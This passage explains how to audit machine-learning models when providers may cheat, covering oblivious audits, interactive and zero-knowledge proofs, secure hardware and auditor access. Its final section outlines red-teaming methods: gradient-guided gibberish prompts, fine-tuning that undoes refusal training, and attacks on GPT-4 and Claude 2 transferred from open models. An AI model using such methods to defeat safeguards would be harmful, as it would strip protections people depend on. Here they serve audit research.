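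Random sampling can also be manipulation-proof if the sample is large enough to give an accurate estimate for every model in the class at once. If the provider then swaps in another model from the class that gives the same answers on the sample, the estimated gap is unchanged, so the new model's true gap must be close to that estimate. As with testing many subgroups, the required sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of models. A linear model with ten 16-bit weights has 2¹⁶⁰ possible versions, so estimating one approval rate to within five percentage points takes about 23,000 queries, compared with 738 for a single fixed model. For a network with a billion such weights, the same formula gives about two trillion queries.

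| Strategy | Queries for a manipulation-proof estimate (order of magnitude) | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | ln\|H\| / ε² | Large classes need huge samples |
| Best deterministic adaptive strategy | Cost(H), never more than ln\|H\| / ε² | Finding the best query is intractable |
| Practical adaptive algorithm | Cost(H) times logarithmic factors | The auditor must train many models of the bank's type |

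Yan and Zhang tested the practical algorithm on logistic regression models for the COMPAS data and a student dataset, using 20 to 120 queries. It left a smaller diameter than random sampling or a standard active-learning method at every query budget. Neither adaptive method was always best at the easier problem of estimating the current gap. The method in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (2024) avoids reconstructing the model, but still needs on the order of 1/ε² queries for group fairness, up to logarithmic factors.

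### Why flexible models are harder to audit

Yan and Zhang give an example in which an accurate estimate offers almost no protection against later changes to the model. Suppose group A has 20,000 members and the auditor queries a random half of them. The estimate of the group's approval rate is accurate to about one percentage point. But if the bank's class of models allows any decision on the other 10,000, the bank can later approve all or none of them, so the group's approval rate can end up anywhere in a 50-point range.

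Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, turn this into a theorem. If the class contains every possible assignment of decisions to applicants, then after any audit

diameter = 2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried)

The proof compares the largest and smallest possible gaps. The gap is largest if the new model approves every unqueried member of group A and refuses every unqueried member of group B, and smallest if it does the opposite. Queried applicants count the same in both cases, so going from one to the other changes group A's approval rate by its unqueried share and group B's by its unqueried share. The diameter is the sum of these two shares. It depends only on how many people are queried in each group, so an auditor who picks them at random does as well as one who picks the same numbers strategically.

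With 10,000 possible applicants in each group and 1,000 queries to each, the diameter is 1.8 out of a maximum of 2. The auditor would have to query 95% of possible applicants to guarantee the gap to within five points whatever the bank does next. The theorem also applies to an auditor who doesn't know what type of model the bank uses, since that auditor can't rule out any pattern of decisions.

Few banks would want the extreme models in this proof, which ignore creditworthiness. The diameter measures what the auditor's evidence rules out, and a large one doesn't mean that the bank is likely to exploit it. Real model classes are also smaller than the set of all functions. Godinot and colleagues extend the argument to models that can fit any answers on a limited audit set and still follow a chosen pattern elsewhere with few errors. The relevant pattern is group membership, so the model's inputs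 have to reveal each person's group, directly or through proxies. Their formal bound for this case is zero or negative when the auditor queries the same share of both groups, so it doesn't prove that random sampling is still the best strategy.

The experiments by Godinot and colleagues are more informative about ordinary models. They tested four types of model (linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees), with 500 combinations of settings, on three tabular datasets of 395 to about 22,000 people. They measured model capacity, meaning how freely a type of model can fit arbitrary answers, by how well it could learn random labels. They then simulated random audits of a tenth of each dataset and calculated the average remaining diameter, which rose with capacity on all three datasets. The most flexible tree models came close to the theoretical maximum on the income and student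 data. The effect was smaller on COMPAS, where no model had much capacity.

The settings that predicted best on new data mostly had low capacity and a diameter near zero, at least on the two larger datasets. An honest bank that only wanted an accurate model of this kind would therefore be fairly easy to audit. But the bank chooses the class before the audit, and in most cases choosing the hardest one to audit reduced the best achievable accuracy by less than one percentage point. Using the most unfair model in that class could reduce accuracy far more, but the experiments did not measure this. They also did not include large neural networks, which can have very high capacity.

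Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators should either get more than black-box access or require certificates from providers. If a bank committed to its model's weights and later proved that it still used them, that would directly address the risk of it switching models after the audit.

### Answers meant only for the auditor

A bank that falsifies its answers can use a compliant model to answer every query. The auditor then sees what an honest bank with that model would have sent, so more queries of the same kind will not expose the deception. Ajarra and Basu show that an auditor can handle a milder problem, in which the bank corrupts each comparison between applicants with probability below one half, regardless of what happened earlier in the audit. Their adapted algorithm needs about as many queries as the original, plus a term that depends on the amount of corruption. A bank that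 always lies about certain applicants violates the assumption that the probability of corruption stays below one half.

The auditor of such a bank has to know something about the right answers in advance. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) describes this knowledge as a set of plausible models. The auditor tests whether the bank's answers are fair and whether they could come from a plausible model. For example, the auditor might have records of which past borrowers repaid, and count a model as plausible if its error on those records is below a tolerance τ.

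This doesn't work if the records are public. A bank that knows them and the tolerance can look for answers that pass both tests. Such answers exist unless the auditor's knowledge already rules out every fair model, in which case there was no need for an audit. If the records are private, the bank's best option is to change as few of its real model's answers as possible. Each change it makes to even out the groups may contradict an outcome the auditor knows.

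Garcia Bourrée and colleagues calculate the chance of detection geometrically. A list of n answers is a point in n-dimensional space. The plausible lists form a ball of radius τ around the true outcomes, and the perfectly fair lists form a flat surface at a distance δ from the ball's centre. The bank moves from its honest answers to the nearest point on the surface, and the auditor detects this if that point lies outside the ball. If repayment rates are equal in both groups, δ is zero and the surface runs through the centre. The nearest point is then always inside the ball, so the auditor cannot detect the change. If δ equals τ, detection is certain. For values of δ in between, they assume that all plausible models are equally likely, which is convenient but hard to justify for a real bank.

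The experiments were less encouraging than the geometry. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated audits of models that predicted employment from US census data or recognised attributes of celebrities in photographs. Providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Even honest providers' models differed from the auditor's labels on roughly 10% to 20% of records, so a dishonest provider's manipulated answers could pass as ordinary errors. With up to 5,000 labelled records, the gap that a provider could conceal fell to zero in only one of four cases, recognising whether someone was smiling, which is an easy task on which good models make few errors. Loan repayment is much harder to predict, so private records alone would probably give an auditor of the bank limited protection.

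The answers that real users receive are a better reference. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing the provider's audit interface with a second source, such as the interface that ordinary users see. If the auditor can match the same application exactly in both, a single discrepancy reveals manipulation. Often the records don't match exactly. For example, an audit interface might list an applicant's gender while the public form contains only a name. A simple rule that guesses gender from French first names is right 94.2% of the time, so even an honest provider would produce some apparent mismatches. The auditor therefore raises an alarm only if there are more mismatches than the rule's errors would explain.

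In a simulation on census income data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report about 70% detection with 127 cross-checks among 750 queries. Their formula gives a probability close to 100% for the same inputs, so the 70% figure is only a rough guide. Two conditions matter more than the exact detection rate. The auditor must estimate the matching rule's error rate independently, because a provider that could exaggerate it could pass off false answers as noise. The provider must also be unable to recognise the auditor among its users. An auditor with more access to the model may have other ways to spot a false answer, which *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests on small synthetic models.

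### How few false answers it takes

Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements in its public ad library, then repeatedly run the same searches and deleted the advertisements they turned up. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites this case as a reason to hide the auditor's queries from the provider.

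A provider that can see the queries needs very few false answers. In an audit with 200 applicants from each group, one changed answer moves a group's approval rate by half a point. Hiding a gap of 0.01, or one percentage point above the limit, therefore takes two changed answers out of 400. In general, the provider must change at least

(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group in the audit

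answers, rounded up. If the smaller group has only 40 members, a single answer is enough to hide one point.

The auditor can plant check queries, for which they already know what the provider tells its users. Suppose there are k check queries among n queries in total, and the provider changes m answers. Let q be the probability that the provider fails to recognise a check query as one. The probability of catching at least one false answer is then

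1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

If the provider cannot recognise any of the 20 check queries (q = 1), the auditor has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰) of detecting a provider that changes 2 of the 400 answers, and about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) if it changes 40. To have a 95% chance of detecting a provider that changes only two, the auditor would need to know the genuine answer to about 310 of the 400 queries, which would leave little reason to query the provider.

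### Hiding the audit set inside a larger one

Godinot and colleagues instead try to force the provider to change more answers. In their oblivious audit, the provider doesn't know which of its answers the auditor will read. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and the bank agree on a large candidate set of applications, for example 2,000.
2. The bank runs its model on all of them, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest that fixes the table's contents.
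3. The auditor secretly draws a random audit set, say 400 of the 2,000, and retrieves only those answers.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the retrieved answers and decides whether the bank passes.

The auditor retrieves an entry using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in someone else's database without revealing which one. The auditor sends an encrypted list with a one at the wanted position and zeros everywhere else. The bank multiplies its table by this list without decrypting it, and returns the result. The zeros cancel every other entry, so the auditor decrypts the result and gets only the wanted one. The bank does the same calculation whichever entry the auditor wants, so it learns nothing about the choice. The digest lets the auditor check that the bank has not altered the table in the meantime.

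The cryptography requires little computing time or network traffic. For a 128 KiB table, which holds about a million yes-or-no answers, Godinot and colleagues measured about one millisecond of computing time and 8 KiB of traffic. An 8 GiB table took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 MiB. These figures exclude the one-off preparation of the table. The bank also has to run its model on the whole candidate set instead of only the audit set, which takes little time for a loan model but could require a lot of computation for a large language model.

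Hiding the audit set helps indirectly, because the bank can no longer be sure of passing. The chance of detection depends on the share of answers the bank changes, and a larger candidate set doesn't raise that share by itself. But if the bank brings the gap in the candidate set down exactly to the limit, a random audit set will show a larger gap about half the time. To pass more reliably, the bank has to change more answers than the limit requires, which makes detection more likely.

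The following figures assume a bank with a true gap of six points, a limit of five points, groups of equal size and 20 perfectly hidden check queries. The chances of passing also assume approval rates near 60%.

| What the bank does | Answers changed | Chance that a check query catches it | Chance that the measured gap is within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the 400 queries and reduces their gap to the limit | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 9.5% | 100% |
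| Can't see the queries and reduces the candidate set's gap to the limit | 10 of 2,000 (0.5%) | 9.5% | about 50% |
| Can't see the queries and removes the candidate set's gap entirely | 60 of 2,000 (3%) | 46% | about 75% |

Even the last bank often fails, because 400 queries are too few to measure a gap precisely enough for a five-point limit. An honest bank with no gap would fail just as often. A larger audit set would reduce this problem, but would also let a dishonest bank pass with a smaller correction. Whether a 46% risk of detection would deter the bank depends on the penalty.

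Godinot and colleagues prove that a bank can pass with probability at least 1 − δ if it changes

(true gap − permitted gap + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n)) × N

answers, where n and N are the sizes of the smaller group in the audit set and in the candidate set. They present this as a measure of how hard manipulation becomes. However, the theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, and fewer might do. The square root is a safety margin against an unlucky sample. With 200 applicants per group and a 95% chance of passing, it comes to 21 points, so a bank facing a five-point limit could not reach the required target even by removing its gap completely.

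The paper's experiments showed the same pattern. Godinot and colleagues trained models on data about credit-card defaults, COMPAS and hate speech on Twitter, and measured the gaps for seven combinations of dataset and group. They then used their formulas to calculate how likely an auditor would be to catch a provider that needed to hide half of its gap. With 50 check queries, the oblivious audit raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90% for race in COMPAS, from 20% to 36% for gender in the credit-card data, and from 1.5% to 2.8% for language in the Twitter data, where the smaller group made up 8% of the candidates.

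The doubling depends on how the comparison was set up. In all seven cases the safety margin was larger than the permitted gap, so the calculation assumed that the provider would remove its whole gap in the oblivious audit but only half of it in the ordinary one. A provider that removed half in both would have changed the same share of answers in each audit and faced the same chance of detection, but it would have had about a 50% chance of failing the oblivious audit.

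The method also works only if a regulator can make the bank label the whole candidate set and run the retrieval protocol, and if both sides agree on candidates who resemble the bank's real customers. The bank knows who the candidates are, so it can treat all of them differently from everyone else. Private information retrieval can't reveal this, because the digest only fixes the answers in the table, which may differ from the ones customers would get. Encrypting the queries and running the model directly on them would remove the need for a shared list, but Godinot and colleagues consider this too slow and too hard to adapt to different models for most audits.

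The auditor therefore relies on the check queries to catch a bank that falsifies the whole table. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the answers to these queries from the provider's public interface or from crowdworkers, but crowdworkers can at best supply the correct outcomes, not the model's answers. The credit-card models in their study were right about 82% of the time, so an honest provider's answers would differ from at least one of 20 correct outcomes 98% of the time. The detection formula treats a single mismatch as proof of manipulation, so it applies only if the auditor knows what the model tells real customers.

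## Proofs that the provider supplies and the auditor checks

A provider knows its model better than any auditor does and usually has more computers and staff. It also gains the most from a good result, because it may need a certificate before it can sell the system. It therefore makes sense for the provider to produce the evidence, as long as the auditor can easily detect false evidence.

In an interactive proof, a prover with large resources tries to convince a verifier with small ones, and the verifier assumes that the prover may lie. In an audit, the provider is the prover and the auditor is the verifier. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take years, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. A model's error rate has no such simple check, so the verifier makes random checks that the prover can't predict.

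### Moving the work to the provider

Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff applied this idea to machine learning in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021). They call their version PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct", the term in learning theory for a result that is very likely to be nearly right. The claim is that a model h is almost as accurate as the best model in its class:

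error(h) ≤ α × (lowest error in the class) + ε

If α is 1, ε is 0.02, and the best possible linear loan model misclassifies 15% of applicants, then a bank that passes has shown that its own linear model misclassifies at most 17%. In one setting that Couteau and colleagues describe, the auditor has only random labelled examples, while the provider can look up the label of any input it chooses. The auditor asks the provider for labels and arranges the requests so that it can check some of the answers against examples it already has.

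PAC verification can show that a bank isn't using a needlessly inaccurate model, but it doesn't establish whether an approval gap is below five points. The 2026 protocol of Couteau and colleagues verifies a stated rate, whether good or bad, so it covers every criterion that they reduce to averages.

Suppose the bank claims that 10% of its customer-service chatbot's answers contain a mistake about fees. Judging an answer takes a human reviewer several minutes, so evaluations are expensive. The parties agree that the auditor should accept if the true rate is within one point of the claim, and reject if it is more than six points away. The difference between these two tolerances, here 0.05, is the tolerance gap g. If the true rate falls between them, either verdict is allowed. The audit then runs as follows:

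1. The auditor draws a random sample of conversations and sends it to the bank.
2. The bank's reviewers judge every answer, and the bank reports the total number of mistakes.
3. The auditor checks that this total is close enough to the claimed 10%.
4. The auditor secretly picks one conversation. The bank splits the sample into two halves and states how many mistakes each contains. The auditor checks that the two numbers add up, then names the half with the secret conversation in it. The bank splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one conversation is left.
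5. The auditor's own reviewer judges that conversation, and the auditor compares the verdict with the bank's.
6. The auditor repeats steps 4 and 5 with new secret picks.

Suppose a sample of 400 conversations contains 64 mistakes and the bank reports 40. At every split, the bank must divide the 24 missing mistakes between the two halves before it knows which half the auditor will follow. Couteau and colleagues prove that, however the bank divides them, each round exposes a contradiction with a probability of at least the number of missing mistakes divided by the sample size, here 24/400 or 6%. The auditor therefore catches the bank at least 71% of the time with twenty rounds and at least 95% of the time with fifty.

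The bank could also return all 400 verdicts at once and let the auditor recheck a random few. This needs about as many evaluations as splitting does. Splitting only reduces how much data the bank sends, which matters little when the auditor has already sent the bank 400 whole conversations.

In general, the provider evaluates on the order of 1/g² cases and the auditor on the order of 1/g, or 400 and 20 when g = 0.05. These figures omit large constants. To keep the probability of each kind of wrong verdict below 5%, the formula in the proof requires about 14,000 evaluations by the bank. With simple rechecking, the auditor would need about 300. An auditor working alone could reach the same verdict with about 3,000, so the bank's proof reduces the auditor's evaluations by a factor of ten. This factor grows as the gap shrinks, to about fifty for a gap of one point.

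Couteau and colleagues also prove that the provider and auditor together need on the order of 1/g² evaluations under any protocol. The protocol therefore moves work to the provider without removing it. An honest provider must also accept some risk of failing by chance, because a protocol that never rejected a true claim would require both sides together to evaluate a substantial share of all possible cases.

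### Real customers or generated ones

With real conversations, the auditor evaluates only a few but still has to collect the whole sample. Suppose the chatbot's true error rate is 16%, and the bank wants the auditor to believe it is 10%. The bank can send the same messages that an honest bank with a 10% rate would send. Only the auditor's own random draws can then distinguish the two cases, even if judging answers took no effort. The bank can't supply the sample, since it could pick conversations that went well.

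The exception is a claim close to 0% or 100%. If the bank claims no mistakes, about 60 conversations without a mistake are enough to rule out a mistake rate above 5%, by the rule of three.

The protocol is therefore most useful when judging a case takes much more work than collecting it. This is plausible for a chatbot whose answers need expert review, but less so for a loan model, because the model decides in a fraction of a second and records of real applicants are hard to get.

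An auditor who uses generated data doesn't need to collect a sample. A generator is a program that turns a random number, called a seed, into a test case, and the same seed always produces the same case. The auditor can specify a long list of seeds with two random numbers, a and b, by making the j-th seed a × j + b in a suitable kind of arithmetic. The bank generates and evaluates every case on the list, while the auditor generates only the cases they check, roughly 20 instead of 400.

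The seeds can also come from a public source. The parties first fix the model, the generator, the evaluation rules and a formula for deriving seeds. They then wait for a lottery draw, or for a value from a service that publishes random numbers at regular intervals. Nobody could have prepared the model for the resulting test set, which anyone can reconstruct. The bank evaluates the model on it once, and any number of auditors can check the results. Testing ten criteria instead of one increases the bank's sample only from about 14,000 cases to 21,000, but each criterion that needs a human verdict requires its own reviews. Each auditor still has to choose in secret which results to check, because a bank that knew the choices in advance could falsify the other results.

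However, the result applies only to generated customers. If the generator writes clear, polite questions, the auditor learns little about how the chatbot handles confused or angry people. As noted earlier, this mismatch matters most for small groups, and limiting it may require the large real sample that the auditor was trying to avoid.

### When the graders disagree

So far, we have assumed that the bank's reviewers and the auditor's judge every answer alike. In practice they will sometimes disagree about whether an answer is harmful or misleading, so even an honest bank will fail some of the auditor's checks. Couteau and colleagues let the auditor tolerate a certain number of mismatches, but a dishonest bank can exploit that tolerance.

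Let κ be the share of answers on which the two teams disagree. An honest bank's rate can look up to κ worse to the auditor than to the bank, and a dishonest bank's rate can look up to κ better. The usable gap is therefore

η = g − 2κ

The provider's work grows in proportion to 1/η² and the auditor's in proportion to g/η². For a tolerance gap of five points, again without constants, this gives:

| Disagreement between graders | Usable gap | Provider's evaluations | Auditor's evaluations |
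|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 points | 400 | 20 |
| 1% | 3 points | 1,100 | 56 |
| 2% | 1 point | 10,000 | 500 |
| 2.5% | none | protocol fails | protocol fails |

No protocol can work if the two sides disagree on a share of cases larger than half the gap between the claimed rate and the rate at which the auditor should reject the claim, however many cases they evaluate. Suppose the bank claims that none of its chatbot's answers are harmful, and the auditor should reject this if the bank's own reviewers would flag more than 5%. The auditor's reviewers flag 3%. The claim is true if the bank's reviewers would flag none, but false if they would flag the same 3% and another 3% that the auditor's reviewers let pass. In both cases the teams disagree on 3% of answers and the auditor sees the same evidence, so the auditor can't tell whether the claim is true.

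Ratings on a scale cause a similar problem, because small differences on every answer add up. Couteau and colleagues offer a variant that ignores differences below an agreed size. In their example, ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 can differ by 0.1 on any answer, and the usable gap is 0.01. With the variant, the auditor needs on the order of 100 evaluations instead of 2,100.

The protocol certifies the rate as judged by the provider's graders and assumes that disagreement stays within the stated limit. The auditor must check this separately, for example by having both teams label the same answers before the audit. Disagreement of only a few per cent seems optimistic for judgements as contested as harmfulness, and if it is higher, a five-point gap may be too narrow to test this way.

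### Sealing the loan model

The interactive protocols also assume that the model stays the same throughout, so their guarantees do not hold if the bank can change it after seeing the test set. Cryptographic commitments can enforce this assumption, and zero-knowledge proofs let the bank keep the model secret while the auditor checks it.

The bank commits to its model by feeding the weights and a random number into a public algorithm, which returns a short string of characters called the seal. A good seal must be hiding, which means that nobody can learn the weights from it. Without the random number, someone who suspected that the bank used a particular model could seal that model and check whether the two seals matched. A good seal must also be binding, which means that the bank can't feasibly find a second model that fits it.

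To prove a statement about the sealed weights, the bank first rewrites the model's calculation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, keeping only the remainders after division by a large prime. Some steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, don't fit this form. For those, the bank proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table of permitted pairs.

The bank then encodes the intermediate results in polynomials and commits to them. The auditor asks for their values at random points and checks that these satisfy the model's equations. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a single false step causes a mismatch at almost every point. If the degree is a million and the prime has 77 digits, the chance that a random point misses the error is below one in 10⁷⁰. Random masking keeps the values from revealing the weights. In many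 systems a public formula replaces the auditor's random choices, so the bank can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

In the earlier loan example, the bank sealed its model in January and proved in March that the sealed model had refused a certain applicant. Between those dates, the bank could also prove that the sealed model's approval gap on the auditor's test applications was below, say, five points.

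The proof for the applicant addresses a weakness of the oblivious audits, in which the bank could give customers different answers from the ones in its table. If the bank used another model for this applicant and that model's decision differed from the sealed model's, the bank could not produce a valid proof. However, the applicant has to check the proof and confirm that it refers to her real income and debts. If the bank proves only some of its answers, it can use any model for the rest.

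In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) work through a similar case, in which a financial institution proves that an approved model produced its credit-risk scores. They also seal the list of approved inputs so that the institution can't substitute convenient data. They warn that the proof covers only the sealed model, which may differ from the one running in production. The proof applies to a version of the model converted to whole numbers, whose results can differ from the original's by about one part in a thousand.

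Some judgements can't be expressed as arithmetic. A bank can prove that the sealed chatbot wrote a certain answer, but a person still has to decide whether the answer is misleading. An audit might therefore use zero-knowledge proofs to establish where the answers came from and the protocol of Couteau and colleagues to assess their quality. These researchers name the connection between cryptographic proofs and their own approach as one of the most important directions for further work.

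### What the proofs cost

Zero-knowledge proofs are already practical for models of the size that banks use to score loans. Scaramuzza and colleagues found that a desktop computer took about 0.7 seconds to prove one decision by a small neural network trained on German credit data. At that speed, a bank could prove its decisions on 10,000 test applications one by one in about two hours.

Language models are much larger, and the most recent figures for them come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The provider seals the model, the auditor then picks texts, and the provider proves how well the sealed model predicts each next word. The auditor can choose other scores, such as the difference in prediction error between texts about two groups. For a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), the paper reports proving times on one graphics processor of 41 to 59 seconds for models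 with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second in each case.

Liang and colleagues estimated these figures for a complete proof by timing the separate operations on synthetic numbers and adding up the results, so a full run on a real model may take longer. At 50 seconds per text, an audit with 10,000 texts would occupy one processor for almost six days. A company that trains language models could afford that, but the leading commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters.

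| What the provider proves | Model | Parameters | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loan decision | small neural network | 7,800 | 0.7 seconds | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| Score on one text of 512 tokens | four language models | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
| Score on one text of 512 tokens | language model | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
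| One training step, with ZkAudit | image classifier | 3.5 million | 328 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
| One training step, with Kaizen | image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 seconds | Liang and colleagues |

Proving every answer from a busy chatbot would be far too slow. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system called IMMACULATE, in which the provider records every request in a tamper-evident chain and proves only a random sample. If a provider used the wrong model for 1% of its answers, and those answers differed from the right model's, 300 randomly chosen proofs would expose the substitution about 95% of the time. A provider that cheated only one applicant would probably escape detection.

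### Proofs of training

A regulator may want to know how the bank trained the model, for example whether it left out the column that records group membership. In a proof of training, the provider seals its training data as well as its model and proves that running a stated training algorithm on the sealed data produces the sealed model.

ZkAudit, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues published in 2024, combines such a proof with audits of the data and the finished model. Scaramuzza and colleagues list censorship, copyright and counterfactual questions among its uses. For instance, a provider could prove that a certain copyrighted work is absent from the sealed training data without revealing the data. The system handles image classifiers and recommendation models of moderate size.

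Training is slow to prove because it repeats a calculation many thousands of times, and the provider has to prove every repetition. At 328 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps with ZkAudit would take 38 days. Tan, Gascón and colleagues estimate in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) that a step-by-step proof for VGG-11, an image classifier of about ten million parameters, would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years.

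Alternatives that need less computation prove something about the finished model instead. zkLLMPoT is one of them, although its name stands for a proof of training. It proves how the sealed model scores on the auditor's texts, but not how the provider trained it. That can be enough to check a company's claim that it specialised a model for medicine, since the model's prediction error on medical texts should have fallen and the auditor can set a threshold accordingly. It is not enough if the regulator is asking about the training data.

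Tan and colleagues assess a model's quality indirectly by repeatedly nudging its trained weights and measuring how much its error on the training data rises. Models whose error stays low tend to do better on new data. A zero-knowledge proof of this measurement took 89 minutes for VGG-11. In their experiments, the measure also flagged overfitted models and models with hidden triggers that ordinary test accuracy missed. However, the measure is only correlated with performance on new data, so a proof that the provider calculated it correctly doesn't guarantee that the model will perform well.

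### Secure hardware

A provider can avoid most of this overhead by running the model in a trusted execution environment. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a dedicated module of a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The chip records a digital fingerprint of the program it loads, runs the program and signs a statement, called an attestation, that links the fingerprint to the output. An applicant could check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the audited model.

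The chip runs the model as ordinary software, so the bank doesn't have to turn every multiplication into part of a proof. Scaramuzza and colleagues count secure hardware among the lighter alternatives to full zero-knowledge proofs, which they say are several orders of magnitude slower than running the model.

In exchange, the auditor has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. A design flaw or a stolen signing key could allow false attestations, and the machine may be in the provider's building, with plenty of time for the provider to tamper with it. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on the machine that produced it, but it requires other kinds of trust. Some proof systems begin with a setup ceremony that produces secret numbers, and anyone who kept these could forge proofs. Many also rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, which matters if a court may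 examine the proof decades later.

The bank could combine the two, using a zero-knowledge proof once to show that the sealed model passes the audit, and secure hardware every day to show that this is the model it runs. For a large language model, this seems more realistic than a proof for every answer. Neither tool helps if the test was misleading.

### Test data that the provider has not seen

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model certified as more than 99% accurate on a known test set could be less than 30% accurate on fresh data from the same population. It also showed that six of nine published certification schemes were at least partly vulnerable to this problem.

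The cryptography in these schemes is sound, but a proof about a fixed test set only establishes how the sealed model performs on those records. The model may perform quite differently on others. The result can be misleading if the provider knows any of the test data before sealing the model. This is common in practice, because many schemes use public datasets or don't specify when the provider sees the data. Proving that the provider followed the training algorithm correctly doesn't solve the problem, and neither did the standard statistical tests Luck and colleagues used to compare the training and test data. Even the three schemes that avoid the problem give guarantees only for the records they test.

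The repair is to make the test data independent of both the model and its training data. Luck and colleagues achieve this by fixing the order of the steps:

1. The bank seals its model.
2. The auditor then draws fresh test records at random from the population and sends them to the bank.
3. The bank proves in zero knowledge how the sealed model performs on them.

This requires no new cryptography. An existing scheme for proving the accuracy of decision trees, for example, can serve as the third step unchanged.

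The guarantee now covers the population, with a margin for sampling error. Suppose the model's true error rate should be at most 5%. The auditor draws 10,000 records and passes the model if it is wrong on no more than 7% of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a model that meets the 5% limit fails with a probability of at most

2 exp(−2 × 10,000 × 0.02²) ≈ 0.0007

A model whose true error rate is above 9% passes with at most the same probability. The auditor needs 40,000 records to halve the margin, passing models at 6% and ruling out those above 7%.

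The order matters because Hoeffding's inequality requires the model to be chosen independently of the sample. A bank that sees the records first can search all the models in its class for one that the sample misrepresents. Guarding against that could require trillions of records for a large network, as in the earlier calculation for manipulation-proof audits, whereas 10,000 are enough if the bank seals its model first.

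The right order isn't sufficient if the auditor draws the records from the bank's own archive, because the bank may have trained the model on some of them and the model may have memorised their outcomes. The auditor needs a source that the bank hasn't used, and its records still have to resemble those of the bank's real applicants.

Regular audits also need a steady supply of fresh test data, because the auditor can't test the bank's next model on records the bank has already seen. The same restriction applies to the lottery-based test sets of Couteau and colleagues. Many auditors can share such a set because the draw takes place after the bank has fixed its model, but an updated model needs a new certificate and a new draw.

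Claims about training are harder to repair, because the bank chooses the training data and the auditor can't replace them with an independent sample. Luck and colleagues discuss proofs of differentially private training, a method that adds random noise so that the model reveals little about any one person. These proofs show that the bank added the prescribed noise, but privacy also depends on assumptions about the data that the bank could violate. Tan and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that someone has authenticated the training data. One possible solution, which Luck and colleagues leave to future work, is for each person to digitally sign their own record. The bank would then prove that every record in the training set has a valid signature from a different person.

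## How much access to the model an auditor needs

Cryptographic proofs let a provider keep its weights secret, but only when the claim is precise enough to prove. Most audits still require someone to examine the model, and researchers disagree about how much access that person needs. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access can't support a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur consider it the minimum every auditor should get, and enough for many questions about behaviour.

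### What queries can and can't show

The main argument for giving auditors more access is that it helps them find rare failures. An auditor who can only send queries has to guess which inputs might make a chatbot give dangerous instructions. An auditor with the weights can calculate a gradient, which shows how the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input, and use it to adjust the input step by step towards one that causes a failure. On image models, this works much better than unguided search. Text is harder because words can't change by small amounts, but Casper and colleagues describe methods that use gradients to choose which words to replace. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them.

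An auditor who has the weights can also train the model further. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of that training. If the fine-tuned chatbot explains how to commit a crime, someone who steals the weights, or a customer who is allowed to fine-tune the model, could get the same help.

Internal activity can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. Querying the chatbot may turn up examples, but finding none proves little. If none of the classifiers the auditor tries can predict from the model's internal activity whether a user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the chatbot probably isn't adapting its answers to that claim, though a classifier the auditor didn't try might still succeed.

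An auditor without the weights can still use some of these methods on an open model, then try the resulting prompts on the closed one. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using gradients from an open model. However, the auditor can't tell how many failures these attacks miss.

Cen and Alur compare access to the trained model with access to the training data, the training procedure and the model's architecture without its weights. Developers can use the same data and procedure to produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, so only the trained model provides direct evidence about the system under audit. Queries are the least intrusive way to get that evidence, and an auditor can reuse the same test on models with different designs. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Because the law is about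 selection rates, Cen and Alur doubt that an auditor who knows the test distribution needs more than queries. Black-box results won't match the system's behaviour in practice if the provider gives the auditor different answers from its users, although Cen and Alur say the match is guaranteed.

They agree that queries can't reveal the developers' intentions, whether they followed good practice, or what someone harmed by a decision could do about it. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's News Feed algorithm gave emoji "reactions" five times the weight of "likes". The company's own data scientists found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who saw only the feed might have noticed the angry posts, but not the weighting that promoted them. Evidence of intent has also mattered more in US lending since the 2026 change to the federal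 credit rule.

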